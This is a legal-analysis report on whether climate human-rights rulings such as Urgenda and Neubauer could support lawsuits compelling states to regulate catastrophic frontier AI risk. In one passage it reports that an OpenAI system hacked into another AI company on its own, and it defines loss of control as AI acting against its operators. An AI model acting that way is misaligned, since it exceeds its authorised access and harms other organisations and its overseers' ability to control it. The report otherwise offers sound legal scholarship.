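# Future-Harm Rights Rulings in European and International Courts as Models for Lawsuits over Frontier AI

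## What a future-harm rights claim is and why it is proposed for AI

A future-harm rights claim is a lawsuit in which people ask a court to find that a state is violating their human or constitutional rights now by doing too little about a danger whose worst effects are years or decades away. Such claims developed in climate litigation. When Urgenda, a Dutch environmental organisation, sued its government in 2013 to force deeper cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, many observers thought the claim too radical for the courts (Rodríguez-Garavito, 2025, *Climate Change on Trial*). Urgenda won in the Supreme Court of the Netherlands in 2019, partly on human rights grounds. Campaigners have filed similar suits in 14 other countries, with mixed results. Rodríguez-Garavito's team counted all climate cases invoking rights between 2005 and 2024 and found 467, 93 per cent of them from 2015 or later.

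Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Private companies develop it, the worst harms people fear from it have not happened, and most governments have written few rules for it. Some scholars argue that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. It is harder to say whether a court would order a state to do so based on the reasoning that won the climate cases. As far as is known, nobody has yet asked a judge to decide this.

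### Duties to refrain and duties to protect

Human rights law places both negative and positive obligations on states. A negative obligation is a duty to leave people alone. For example, police may not torture a suspect, and officials may not read private letters without good reason. A positive obligation is a duty to act to protect people, including from private individuals and companies. The climate rulings rest largely on positive obligations, and a claim about frontier AI would too, because companies rather than states build the models.

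In Europe, both duties come mainly from the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, and its members include the UK and the Netherlands. According to its online guide to how the two treaties apply to AI, *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, a positive obligation may require a state to enact specific legal rules, provide for sanctions, or take practical steps against foreseeable risks. For AI, this may include assessing and reducing the risks. A state must exercise reasonable diligence within its resources, so it does not breach the Convention merely because harm occurs.

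The absence of a law can itself violate a right. In *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985), a man had sexually assaulted a 16-year-old girl with a mental disability. Dutch law required the victim herself to file the complaint, but she was unable to and her father could not do it for her, so prosecutors had no case to bring. The European Court of Human Rights held that this gap in the criminal law violated the girl's right to respect for her private life. The case is a distant precedent for frontier AI, however, because the girl's injury had already happened, she was one identifiable person, and a short amendment would have closed the gap. The climate rulings matter because judges accepted a positive obligation where most of the harm was still to come and would fall on nearly everyone.

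Even where a positive obligation exists, the Strasbourg court leaves national authorities a margin of appreciation, which is the freedom to decide how to meet the Convention, because they are in principle better placed than an international court to judge local needs. A court can therefore find that a state must have some effective rules about a danger but decline to say which ones, which makes it harder for claimants to secure a particular set of rules.

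A claimant against the UK would certainly quote *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), in which the Strasbourg court held that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technologies "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance". The Council of Europe repeats the point for AI. But *Marper* concerned police who kept the DNA of people who had not been convicted. The state was using the technology itself, so the case was about a negative obligation, and a court would have to extend its reasoning somewhat to cover a state that fails to supervise a company.

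### The courts and the force of their rulings

Five courts produced the rulings that matter most here, and they differ a good deal in who can use them.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands hears appeals on points of law in civil, criminal and tax cases, so a claimant reaches it through a district court and a court of appeal. Its judgments bind the parties, and lower Dutch courts follow its reading of the law. In Germany, anyone who alleges that a public authority has violated their own fundamental rights can complain to the Federal Constitutional Court, usually after trying the ordinary courts. Its decisions bind all German courts and authorities, and it can strike down statutes.

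The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, takes complaints from individuals, groups and non-governmental organisations against any of the 46 states in the European Convention on Human Rights, once the complainants have used up their legal remedies in that state. A judgment binds the state that lost, and courts in the other states treat it as authority on what the Convention means.

Only a state or the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights can refer a case to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in San José, Costa Rica, so individuals cannot go to it directly. The court's judgments bind the Latin American and Caribbean states that have accepted its jurisdiction, which neither the United States nor any European state has done. The International Court of Justice in The Hague decides disputes only between states, and its judgments bind those states.

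These last two courts also issue advisory opinions on request, including their 2025 opinions on climate change. An advisory opinion is a formal statement of the law that does not bind states as a judgment does. An association in London or Amsterdam could not enforce either climate opinion, but it could cite them to a national judge as evidence of what international law requires.

| Ruling | Who brought it | Legal basis | Result |
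|---|---|---|---|
| *Urgenda*, Dutch Supreme Court, December 2019 | Urgenda, at first with nearly 900 citizens | Convention rights to life and to private and family life (Articles 2 and 8) | The state had to cut emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by the end of 2020 |
| *SyRI*, District Court of The Hague, February 2020 | Civil rights groups, a trade union and two citizens | Convention right to private life (Article 8) | The court set aside the rules behind a government system for detecting welfare fraud |
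| *Neubauer*, German Constitutional Court, March 2021 | Mainly young people in Germany, with others in Bangladesh and Nepal | Fundamental freedoms in the German constitution, read with its clause on future generations | Parliament had to set out emission cuts for the years after 2030 |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen*, European Court of Human Rights, April 2024 | An association of older Swiss women, and four individuals | Convention rights to private and family life and to a court (Articles 8 and 6) | Switzerland had violated the Convention and had to choose measures to put this right |
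| Climate opinion, Inter-American Court, published July 2025 | Chile and Colombia asked for it | American Convention on Human Rights and related treaties | The court recognised a right to a healthy climate |
| Climate opinion, International Court of Justice, July 2025 | The UN General Assembly asked for it | Climate treaties, customary international law and human rights law | States must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate |

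In *SyRI*, a court applied the Convention against a state over an algorithm. Unlike the others, the case did not concern climate or future harm.

### Which dangers, and why campaigners look to courts

In this report, catastrophic AI risk covers loss of control, where AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot stop or correct them, and large-scale misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Small signs of some of these risks have appeared. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own in July 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that the director general of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, has described rogue actors' interest in AI for attack methods and biological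 weapons. Incidents like the hack are some evidence that developers do not fully control what they build. They are much weaker evidence of a risk of mass death, which a court would have to infer from expert opinion.

Rights lawyers have mostly worried about other problems with AI. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI Bill and a new regulator, but it concentrated on discrimination, privacy and the lack of remedies for people whom AI systems have already harmed. Climate change offers a precedent. In the early 2000s, lawyers preparing an Inuit petition against the United States sought help from large human rights organisations. Rodríguez-Garavito quotes one of the lawyers as saying they were told that human rights were about people whom governments torture or imprison, and that adding global warming would dilute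 them. That view lost ground over the next two decades. It may do so again with AI, or the objection may prove sounder this time.

The most obvious reason to sue is that parliaments have not acted. In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass or escape human control. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it, but the government replied that the bill was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has argued that the UK lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law is an obstacle to training frontier models there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer cited in *UK wants to lead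 the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought Narayan was overstating the law, because copyright owners can sue a developer but training itself is not forbidden.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and that the government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, depends on companies cooperating voluntarily. This may be changing. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

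Climate campaigners faced a similar political blockage. The 2015 Paris Agreement sets a global temperature goal but lets each state choose its own emissions target, and those targets are not binding. Rodríguez-Garavito argues that litigants therefore took the Paris goals and the reports of the UN's climate science panel as a standard, and used human rights law to hold governments to it. AI campaigners have no comparable standard, because no treaty sets a tolerable level of catastrophic AI risk. This is probably the largest difference between the two kinds of claim.

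A claim can also be worth filing even if it is unlikely to win. The Inter-American Commission dismissed the Inuit petition, but the petitioners' leader thought the petition had drawn the world's attention to what warming was doing to the Inuit.

### Suing the companies instead

A limited search of English-language news up to early December 2026 found no rights claim, filed or announced, against any state over frontier AI. The existing lawsuits are American and are against companies.

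The broadest of these lawsuits dates from 12 November 2026. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. They want the court to stop these companies from developing or deploying new AI models. They are suing under a California statute against unfair business practices, and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the health or comfort of a whole community. They rely on past incidents as well as future harm.

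Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own words. The plaintiffs cite an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The Californian statute allows private parties to sue only if they have lost money or property. To show that they qualify, the plaintiffs claim that they had to divert resources from other planned work, Swenson reports.

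American governments have also gone to court, but as plaintiffs. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight, and that eight other states followed with suits in October. California sued too, on 15 November. The state accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

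A claimant who sues a company does not have to prove that the government owed anybody protection. That would be very hard to prove in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the constitutional guarantee of due process does not generally oblige a state to protect people from private violence. But an order against some companies leaves others free to carry on, while an order against a state, if the state obeys it, leads to rules for every developer within its reach, including companies that do not exist yet. An order against a state also requires a judge to tell a government, and perhaps a parliament, what the law must contain, which judges are reluctant to do. Suing a company is not easy either. Lawyers urged caution in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, a news report on whether anyone can sue to stop an AI disaster before it happens.

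### The example claim

In an invented lawsuit, the example claim, an association that campaigns on AI safety asks a national court to declare that the state is violating its residents' rights, and to order the state to make binding rules for frontier AI. Under these rules, a developer would have to assess the risks of its most capable models, let outsiders test them, and get permission from a public authority before training or releasing them. The association does not ask for a ban or for money. Its demands are close to mainstream British proposals. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed several gaps, which include the lack of any legal power to get access to models, the lack of safety evidence before release, and the lack of a power to halt deployment.

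In the first variant, the association sues the UK. Google DeepMind, a leading developer with an American parent company, has its headquarters in London. The Human Rights Act 1998 lets claimants rely on the Convention in British courts, although judges there cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. The state clearly has power over a company that builds frontier models, but its power over frontier AI is limited because firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and DeepMind's parent could move work abroad.

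The second variant is a claim against the Netherlands. Dutch courts look like the friendlier place to sue because they decided *Urgenda* and must set aside a Dutch statute that conflicts with the Convention. But no leading developer is based in the Netherlands, so the association has to explain what Dutch rules would achieve. The Dutch government could also reply that the EU AI Act already regulates the companies that offer frontier models in Europe.

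In either country the association has to get through six steps, and failure at any of them would normally end the case:

1. It needs a legal ground, meaning a right or duty that the court can apply and that obliges the state to protect people from a danger of this kind.
2. It needs standing, the right to bring this particular claim.
3. It has to prove that the danger is serious enough to trigger the duty, although no AI catastrophe has happened and experts disagree about how likely one is.
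4. It has to tie the danger to the state that it is suing, and not just to companies or to other governments.
5. It has to show a breach: the state's existing rules and plans fall short of what the duty requires, even after the court has allowed for the margin of appreciation.
6. It has to ask for a remedy that the court has the power to grant and that the government can carry out.

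## Basing a claim on the protection of life and home, as in Urgenda

The example claim would most naturally rest on the Convention rights on which Urgenda won, the rights to life (Article 2) and to private and family life and the home (Article 8). Neither article mentions the environment or sets a percentage, but Dutch judges derived a precise emissions target from them. An association suing over frontier AI would have to show that courts can derive rules for AI developers from these articles in the same way.

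### The case in three courts

In November 2012 Urgenda asked the Dutch prime minister to commit the state to cutting CO2 emissions by 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020. The environment ministry's state secretary replied that she shared Urgenda's concerns. She wrote that international action had always aimed for a cut of 25 to 40 per cent, but that the world's efforts were falling short. Urgenda then sued on its own behalf and for 886 individuals, asking for a cut of 40 per cent, or failing that at least 25 per cent.

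In 2015, the Hague District Court found that existing policy would cut emissions by only 14 to 17 per cent, and ordered the state to cut them by at least 25 per cent by the end of 2020. The court based its order on the Dutch law of negligence, adapting tests from a 1965 case about an open cellar hatch: how bad the harm would be, how likely it was, and how burdensome the precautions were. It held that Urgenda could not itself be a victim under the European Convention on Human Rights, because a foundation cannot be physically injured or have its private life invaded. The court therefore used Articles 2 and 8 only to interpret the state's duty of care.

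The Hague Court of Appeal (2018) upheld the order but changed its legal basis. It held that the Convention's victim rule governs only who may complain to the Strasbourg court. Dutch law decides who may sue in a Dutch court, and it lets organisations sue for the interests of others, so Urgenda could rely directly on the rights of the Dutch population. By then the projected emissions cut had risen to 23 per cent, with a margin of 19 to 27, largely because statisticians had revised the 1990 figure upwards. The research centre behind the forecast said the new outlook was worse for the climate than the old one. The judges considered a real chance of missing 25 per cent unacceptable given how grave the danger was.

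On 20 December 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) rejected the state's last appeal. The state accepted that dangerous climate change was a real threat and that it had to help cut emissions. It had not properly contested Urgenda's assertion that inadequate climate policy would claim hundreds of thousands of victims in Western Europe in the second half of the century. It denied only that Articles 2 and 8 obliged it to act, and that it had to cut emissions by 25 per cent by 2020. According to International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*, the judgment increased the pressure on the government to speed up climate measures it was already preparing.

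### From the right to life to a duty to act

The Supreme Court started from European Court of Human Rights case law, which requires a state that knows of a "real and immediate risk" to people's lives to take suitable steps against it. This duty covers hazardous industry, whether or not the state runs it. Article 8 adds a similar duty where environmental damage could seriously disrupt people's lives at home, even if nobody falls ill. The two duties largely overlap for environmental dangers, so the judges considered them together.

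The state objected that climate change was too unspecific a danger, because its causes and effects were global. Its worst effects were also decades away. The judges dealt with the timing by reading "immediate" to mean that the risk directly threatens the people concerned, not that the harm must come soon. They could point to *Taşkın v. Turkey* (2004), in which the Strasbourg court applied Article 8 to pollution that might appear only in twenty to fifty years. Their reading is a little less obvious than the judgment makes it look, because in the unofficial English translation they also describe the risk as "both genuine and imminent", and imminence is normally about time.

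The European Court of Human Rights had already accepted that Articles 2 and 8 of the Convention can protect all the residents of a region from an environmental hazard. The Dutch judges extended this protection to the population of a whole country, part of which could become uninhabitable if the sea level rose sharply.

In line with the precautionary principle, the court held that the harm need not be certain and that a "sufficiently genuine possibility" of it is enough. It also held that once a real and immediate risk exists, a state has no margin of appreciation over whether to act. The state can choose only its means, which must be reasonable and suitable, but the duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden.

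Urgenda's biggest difficulty was that the Netherlands produced only about 0.5 per cent of global emissions. The state calculated that the extra cut came to between 0.04 and 0.09 per cent of the world total. The Supreme Court answered that each country must do "its part". It based this partly on the UN climate convention of 1992, under which every party has obligations according to its responsibility and means, and partly on the rule that states must not cause each other harm. It quoted the UN's International Law Commission's example of several states polluting one river, in which each state is responsible for its own conduct.

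The judges also reasoned that if a small share of global emissions were a defence, a country could easily escape responsibility by pointing to others, and nobody could effectively hold any of them to account. They added that the atmosphere can take only a limited further amount of CO2 before warming passes a given level, so every tonne a country avoids emitting leaves more room, and "no reduction is negligible". The Court of Appeal had already dismissed the state's objection about causation because Urgenda sought an order and no damages, so it was enough to show a real risk.

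### Where the 25 per cent came from

The duty to do one's part does not specify how much a state must cut its emissions. The Supreme Court accepted that dividing up the cuts is in principle a matter for politicians, and that the deals struck at climate conferences are not binding by themselves. But it held that judges can establish a state's minimum fair share where agreement about it is clear enough. The method came from *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), a Strasbourg case about a trade union of municipal workers. The Strasbourg court explained that it interprets the Convention in the light of other international instruments, including ones that the state in question has not ratified, if they show "common ground in modern societies". Dutch judges have to read the Convention as Strasbourg does, so they used the same method.

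The figure itself started life in a table in the 2007 report of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. The table showed how far developed countries' emissions would have to fall below 1990 levels for greenhouse gases in the atmosphere to settle at a given concentration, in parts per million (ppm):

| Concentration | Developed countries' cut by 2020 | Developed countries' cut by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
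| 450 ppm | 25–40% | 80–95% |
| 550 ppm | 10–30% | 40–90% |
| 650 ppm | 0–25% | 30–80% |

The courts got from this table to the order as follows:

1. They took the 450 ppm row, because governments had agreed to limit warming to 2°C and this concentration gave a better than even chance of doing so.
2. They showed that governments had accepted the row's range for 2020. At Cancún in 2010, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol recognised that developed countries as a group would need to cut by 25 to 40 per cent, and governments repeated this at one conference after another up to Paris in 2015.
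3. They applied the group's range to one country. The climate treaties make each state responsible individually, and the Netherlands, a rich country with high emissions per head, had given no reason why it should do less than the group.
4. They held the state to its own record. Until 2011 the Dutch target was 30 per cent, and in 2009 the environment minister told parliament that 25 to 40 per cent was necessary to stay "on a credible track". The government then fell back on an EU target of 20 per cent without giving a scientific reason. Its newer targets for 2030 and 2050, extended back in a straight line, implied 28 per cent by 2020.
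5. They took the bottom of the range. The District Court called 25 per cent the absolute minimum and thought that ordering more would intrude on the state's discretion. Urgenda did not appeal against this, so the higher courts could not go further.

The state replied that the IPCC's next report, of 2013–2014, offered other ways to limit warming to 2°C, with slower cuts at first and faster ones later. The courts were not persuaded, because 87 per cent of those scenarios assumed the removal of CO2 from the air with technology that did not exist on the necessary scale. The state could still have defended a slower path, but it had to explain how this would work, and it said little more than that there "are certainly possibilities".

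The derivation depends on views about fairness as well as science. According to a note to the IPCC table, the ranges combine several methods of dividing the effort between richer and poorer countries. The District Court observed that the passages of the IPCC's work that governments cited at Bali in 2007 covered cuts of 10 to 40 per cent, so agreement on the 450 ppm row came later. The figure was hard for the Dutch state to dispute mainly because its own ministers had used the same range.

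### Whether the judges were making policy

*Should Judges Make Climate Change Law?* (Burgers, 2020) reports that many commentators accused the Dutch courts of overstepping their powers. The objection has force because governments had deliberately kept their conference decisions non-binding, and the judges used human rights to give one of those decisions legal effect. *Climate Constitutionalisation in Europe* (2025) traces the same method through other European climate cases, including one in Belgium where the claimants modelled their case on *Urgenda* and won in two courts. It also concedes that the result can look antidemocratic, since it puts some decisions beyond the reach of a majority.

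The Supreme Court answered that the Dutch constitution requires judges to apply the Convention, including against the government, and that the Convention itself requires an effective remedy in national courts. The judges had set only the legal minimum and had left the state to choose how to meet it. Dutch courts may not order parliament to pass a law with a particular content, but they may order the state to achieve a goal or declare the absence of legislation unlawful. They can derive a specific duty from non-binding agreements only in "clear-cut cases", and the court called this one an "exceptional situation".

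Burgers uses Jürgen Habermas's political theory to defend the courts. On this view, judges may go against a democratic majority only to protect a fundamental right, and they should reinterpret such a right only in ways that society has already come to accept.

The court's answer is more convincing about the means than about the target. How fast to cut emissions is a large part of climate policy, and the judges set the pace for 2020. They could do so with some modesty because the government itself had once thought that pace necessary. Without such prior agreement, the court's answer and Burgers's defence are both much weaker. The method may also give governments a reason to promise less if courts can turn non-binding promises into legal duties.

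### Trying the reasoning on frontier AI

The example claim gains most from the court's reading of "immediate". If the word means directly threatening, the association can argue that an engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond human control threatens everyone in the UK, whether the danger is two years away or twenty. The association also does not have to identify particular victims. But the risk must also be real, and on that point Urgenda benefited from a concession by the Dutch government that a British government would be unwise to repeat.

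The environmental case law on Article 8, which protects the home and private life, is hard to apply to AI. The association would therefore rely mainly on Article 2, which protects life, and the state's duty under it to control dangerous private activities. The European Court of Human Rights has usually applied this duty to activities such as running chemical factories and waste sites. The association would have to persuade a judge that training a frontier model is more like these activities than like writing ordinary software. British judges do not have to follow a Dutch judgment such as Urgenda, and they have generally been reluctant to interpret the Convention more generously than the European Court does.

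The idea that each state must do its part carries over only partly to AI. If the UK could excuse itself by pointing to American and Chinese developers, every other state could find a similar excuse, so the practical reason for the idea still holds. But AI risks often don't add up the way emissions do. Cutting a tonne of CO2 in Rotterdam limits warming whatever happens in Texas, whereas a safety rule in London may make one developer's models safer but do very little about a dangerous model that another company releases abroad. It is also unclear how anyone would measure a state's share of the danger. For the Netherlands, which has no leading developer, the share might be close to zero.

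The Dutch state also warned that stricter limits would drive companies abroad, but the courts rejected this argument because the state brought no evidence for it. The UK would surely make the same argument about Google DeepMind, perhaps with better evidence.

A Dutch claim faces the further problem that the EU AI Act leaves member states much less room to go beyond EU rules than environmental law does. In *Urgenda*, the state argued that it was meeting its EU obligations, and the Supreme Court replied that EU environmental law allows member states to do more. The AI Act sets common rules for a single market and generally prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems unless it expressly allows them, so a Dutch judge would hesitate to order measures that EU law forbids.

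### Looking for common ground on AI

Governments have at least acknowledged the danger. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the UK, the Netherlands, the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration supports the example claim in roughly the way the 1992 climate convention supported Urgenda's, but it sets no limit or timetable. The consensus has also weakened. In February 2025 the UK and the United States declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit, although the British government objected partly because the text dealt too little with national security.

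At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, went further than governments have by promising to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. But each company sets its own thresholds, usually in terms of what a model can do. The common-ground method also relies on international instruments and state practice, which do not include companies' promises.

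The nearest thing to an IPCC report is the International AI Safety Report, which about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published in January 2025. Thirty countries nominated members of its advisory panel. The report summarises the evidence but by design makes no policy recommendations, so it contains nothing like the IPCC's table. It also records wide disagreement among experts about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

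The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is more detailed. Developers that sign it commit to assessing and reducing severe risks from their most capable models and to reporting serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act duties that the code helps companies to meet are binding. Here too, the developer decides what level of risk is acceptable and has to justify it. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold helps to identify models that need closer attention, but it does not set a limit on acceptable risk.

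More political will alone would not produce the missing number. For climate change, scientists could measure the greenhouse gases in the air, governments had agreed on a limit to warming, and climate models connected that limit to the emissions of a given year. AI has no agreed unit of danger, no agreed limit, and no accepted way to calculate how far a particular rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Even if governments agreed that the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe must stay below one in a million, a judge still could not tell whether the UK was doing its part.

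### A minimum without a number

*Urgenda* does offer another basis for a claim. Apart from the 25 per cent target, the Supreme Court held that a state must act with due diligence and must, in some circumstances, properly justify its policy. It quoted *Jugheli v. Georgia* (2017), a Strasbourg case about air pollution from a power plant. The Strasbourg judges said that it was not their task to determine exactly what Georgia should have done, but that the state had to justify the burden on the plant's neighbours with detailed and rigorous data. The government had produced no relevant studies.

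The association could therefore ask for a procedural minimum: that the state assess the risk, make sure it can get the necessary information from developers, and explain publicly why its rules are sufficient. The British government's own record would help the association. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, the government announced that it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but it has not done so. A judge could ask what changed, as with the abandoned Dutch target of 30 per cent, and might find the AI minister's remark about not doing a bill for the sake of it an insufficient explanation.

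Of the three demands in the example claim, risk assessment by developers has the strongest support on this basis, since it appears in both the Seoul commitments and the EU code. Support for outside testing is weaker, because the Seoul companies promised to consider it only "as appropriate" and the EU code allows exceptions. Neither document requires a company to get permission from a public authority before it trains or releases a model, so a judge who followed *Urgenda* closely would probably reject that demand. In the Netherlands the association would also have to reword its claim, because an order to pass a statute containing all three comes too close to dictating the content of legislation. It would be safer to ask for a declaration that the lack of rules is unlawful.

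A procedural minimum would also protect people less than a target does. Statisticians can check whether emissions have fallen by 25 per cent, but a government that only has to assess a risk and give reasons can publish a report, explain why it will do nothing more, and claim to have complied. Judges could still examine whether the reasons hold up, as the Dutch courts did with the plan to postpone emission cuts, but in that case both sides agreed on what the plan had to achieve.

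## Basing a claim on future freedom, as in Neubauer

Fifteen months after *Urgenda*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decided four similar complaints and found that the state had not breached any duty to protect people from climate change. Most of the complainants won anyway, on a ground that only one of the four complaints had stated explicitly. The judges held that the German climate statute already affected people's freedom, because it allowed so much CO2 before 2030 that harsh restrictions would have to follow. Campaigners for AI regulation could make a similar argument that loose rules now will lead to a disaster or a crackdown later.

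The case is named after one complainant, the climate activist Luisa Neubauer. It concerned the Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019, which required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55 per cent below 1990 levels by 2030 and set yearly emission limits for each sector until then. For the years after 2030, the Act only required the government to set further limits in 2025.

The example claim targets the UK or the Netherlands, where nobody can sue under Germany's constitution, the Basic Law. Judges there could only borrow the reasoning in Neubauer. Trying the argument in Germany first still makes sense, because if it fails for AI there, it is unlikely to succeed abroad.

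### Why the claim to protection failed

Article 2(2) of the Basic Law protects life and physical integrity. German courts derive from it a protective duty (*Schutzpflicht*), the German form of a positive obligation. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) accepted that this duty covers climate change, that it extends to future harm, and that it applies regardless of who causes the danger. It also held that Germany could not excuse itself by arguing that it cannot stop warming alone. So far, this reasoning would help a claimant suing over AI.

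The difficulty lies in how strictly the court checks whether the state has done enough. A protective duty does not specify what the state should do, and the court leaves that choice mostly to parliament. It finds a violation only if:

- the state has taken no precautionary measures at all,
- its measures are manifestly unsuitable or "completely inadequate" for reaching the required level of protection, or
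- its measures fall significantly short of that level.

The court applied the last test leniently, though it sounds much stricter than the others. The complainants argued that the Paris temperature goal was too weak, that Germany's 2030 target of a 55 per cent cut in emissions was too weak even for Paris, and that Germany would miss that target. Two studies for government bodies predicted cuts of only 51 and 52.2 per cent. The judges replied that how much warming to allow is a value judgement, which science cannot settle. They thought that adaptation, such as flood protection and cooler cities, might keep people in Germany healthy enough even at 2°C, and that the government still had time to meet the 2030 target.

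A state will usually pass these tests if it has enacted a law that appears substantial. Germany could point to the EU AI Act. A state with no binding rules is more likely to lose, because the court sometimes rules against complete inaction. In December 2021 it held that parliament had violated the constitution by doing nothing to protect disabled people from discrimination if intensive care beds ran out in the pandemic. Even so, a government in the UK's position could answer that it has taken some action, since its AI Security Institute tests models.

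The claimants' one good reply would be that the court was lenient partly because adaptation could make up for weak emission cuts. A state can prepare for cyberattacks and perhaps for engineered pandemics, but it is hard to think of any adaptation that would make a permanent loss of control over AI tolerable.

### The arithmetic of the carbon budget

Any temperature limit implies a carbon budget, a fixed amount of CO2 that the world can still emit. The IPCC estimated the budget from 2018 onwards at 420 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) for a two-in-three chance of staying within 1.5°C, and at 1,170 gigatonnes for 2°C. The German Advisory Council on the Environment, an expert body, chose a limit of 1.75°C and gave Germany a share equal to its 1.1 per cent of world population. This came to 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020 onwards. The court compared that figure with what the statute allowed:

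| | Gigatonnes |
|---|---|
| Germany's CO2 budget from 2020 | 6.7 |
| Emissions allowed by the statute up to 2030, all greenhouse gases | about 7 |
| The part of these that is CO2 (88%) | about 6.2 |
| CO2 budget left after 2030 | about 0.5 |

The court gave only rounded figures, "a good 6" gigatonnes used and less than 1 gigatonne left. The calculation leaves out emissions from land use and from international flights and shipping, and including them would shrink the remainder. In 2031 Germany would still be emitting up to 45 per cent as much as in 1990, so the remainder would barely last a year.

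These figures are rough. The IPCC's uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions was 400 gigatonnes in either direction. Germany's 1.1 per cent share of that is 4.4 gigatonnes, or about two thirds of the national budget. Dividing the world's budget by population is only one of several possible methods, and the Basic Law does not prescribe any of them.

### From an empty budget to a loss of freedom

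Exhausting the emissions budget has legal consequences because Article 20a of the Basic Law stops parliament from simply allowing further emissions. The article obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for the sake of future generations, and the court read it as a duty to reach climate neutrality. Article 20a contains no numerical target, so the court used the one in parliament's climate statute, which adopts the Paris goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. The judges treated this goal as parliament's own specification of what Article 20a requires. Parliament may change the goal, but it must do so openly and justify any weaker one.

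Judges have to balance Article 20a against other interests. It gains weight as climate change gets worse, while the freedom to do things that emit CO2 loses weight. A ban on petrol cars that would be disproportionate today might therefore be lawful in the 2030s, and perhaps even obligatory. The complainants' problem was that their fundamental rights would protect them less and less from such restrictions, because courts would consider the restrictions justified. A later parliament could not undo the damage, since nobody can remove CO2 from the air on a large scale.

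The court held that the climate statute had an "advance interference-like effect" on freedom. Normally a law interferes with a right when it forbids or compels something, and in 2021 the statute had not yet forbidden the complainants from doing anything. Minnerop, in *The ‘Advance Interference-Like Effect’ of Climate Targets*, writes that the decision "revolutionised" the traditional concept of interference. The finding helped the complainants greatly because the state now had to justify the statute, and the judges could ask whether it was proportionate instead of whether it was completely inadequate.

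The court did not find that the statute violated Article 20a itself. The figure of 6.7 gigatonnes was too uncertain to serve as an exact limit, and even on that figure the statute would nearly exhaust the budget without exceeding it. In its proportionality analysis, however, the court weighed the same uncertainty against the state. The true budget could as easily be smaller as larger, and where a law accepts a risk of serious harm to people's rights, the state may have to keep that risk as low as possible. This principle does not depend on Article 20a, because the court took it from a 1978 ruling on a nuclear reactor.

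The statute lacked a plan for the years after 2030. The judges used transport as an example. If parliament announces early that the sector will have very little CO2 to emit from a certain year, companies have a reason to develop alternatives and people can choose jobs that need less travel. When the year comes, the limit restricts their freedom only slightly. Without such notice, they face what the complainants called an "emergency stop". The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to regulate the later cuts in more detail, and left the 55 per cent target as it was.

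### Later complaints

Young people from ten German states soon tried the same argument against the states, with financial support from the environmental organisation Deutsche Umwelthilfe, as Clean Energy Wire reports. In January 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear their eleven complaints, which challenged either a state's climate law or its lack of one. The court's *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding the regulation of greenhouse gas reduction pathways* (2022) states that an advance effect exists only if a "roughly recognisable emissions budget" binds the legislature. Germany as a whole has such a budget, but neither the Basic Law nor federal law divides it among the states. The complainants had the same concern as those in Neubauer, but they lost because nobody could say how much an individual state, such as Bavaria, was still allowed to emit.

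The court added that complainants must generally challenge the whole set of rules on permitted emissions, because a single act or omission cannot normally shift a disproportionate burden into the future. It also turned away a complaint demanding a speed limit on motorways.

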